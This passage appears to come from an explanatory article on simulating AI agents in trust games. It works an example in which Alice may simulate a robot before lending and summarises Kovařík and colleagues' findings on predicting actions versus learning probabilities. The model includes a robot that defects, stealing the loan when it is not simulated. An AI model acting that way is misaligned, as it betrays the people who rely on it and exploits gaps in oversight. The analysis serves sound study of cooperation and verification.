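Let *d* be the probability that the robot defects. In thousands of dollars, Alice expects 20 − 120*d* from lending blindly. If she simulates the robot first, she lends only when it will cooperate, and expects 20(1 − *d*) − 2. The two expected payoffs are equal when *d* is 0.02. Bob gets 20 from a robot that cooperates, and 100 from one that defects if Alice hasn't simulated it. He is indifferent between the two robots if she simulates 80 per cent of the time.

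Alice then expects $17,600 and Bob $20,000, whereas without simulation she would walk away and both would get nothing. When she simulates, she refuses the loan exactly when the robot would have stolen it. A grounded simulation program with private randomness can't do this.

The 2023 paper shows that predicting the action helps both players in every "generalised trust game", meaning a game in which both would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if Bob could commit to a single action. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this result doesn't carry over to learning only the probabilities, which can't help in any game where the robot sees Alice's choice before acting. They also show that deciding whether learning the probabilities creates an equilibrium better for both players is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no efficient test that works for every game.

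However, Kovařík and colleagues also describe games in which the simulated player needs some privacy to cooperate. In these games, the players can be better off when simulation reveals only the probabilities of that player's actions than when it reveals the action itself.
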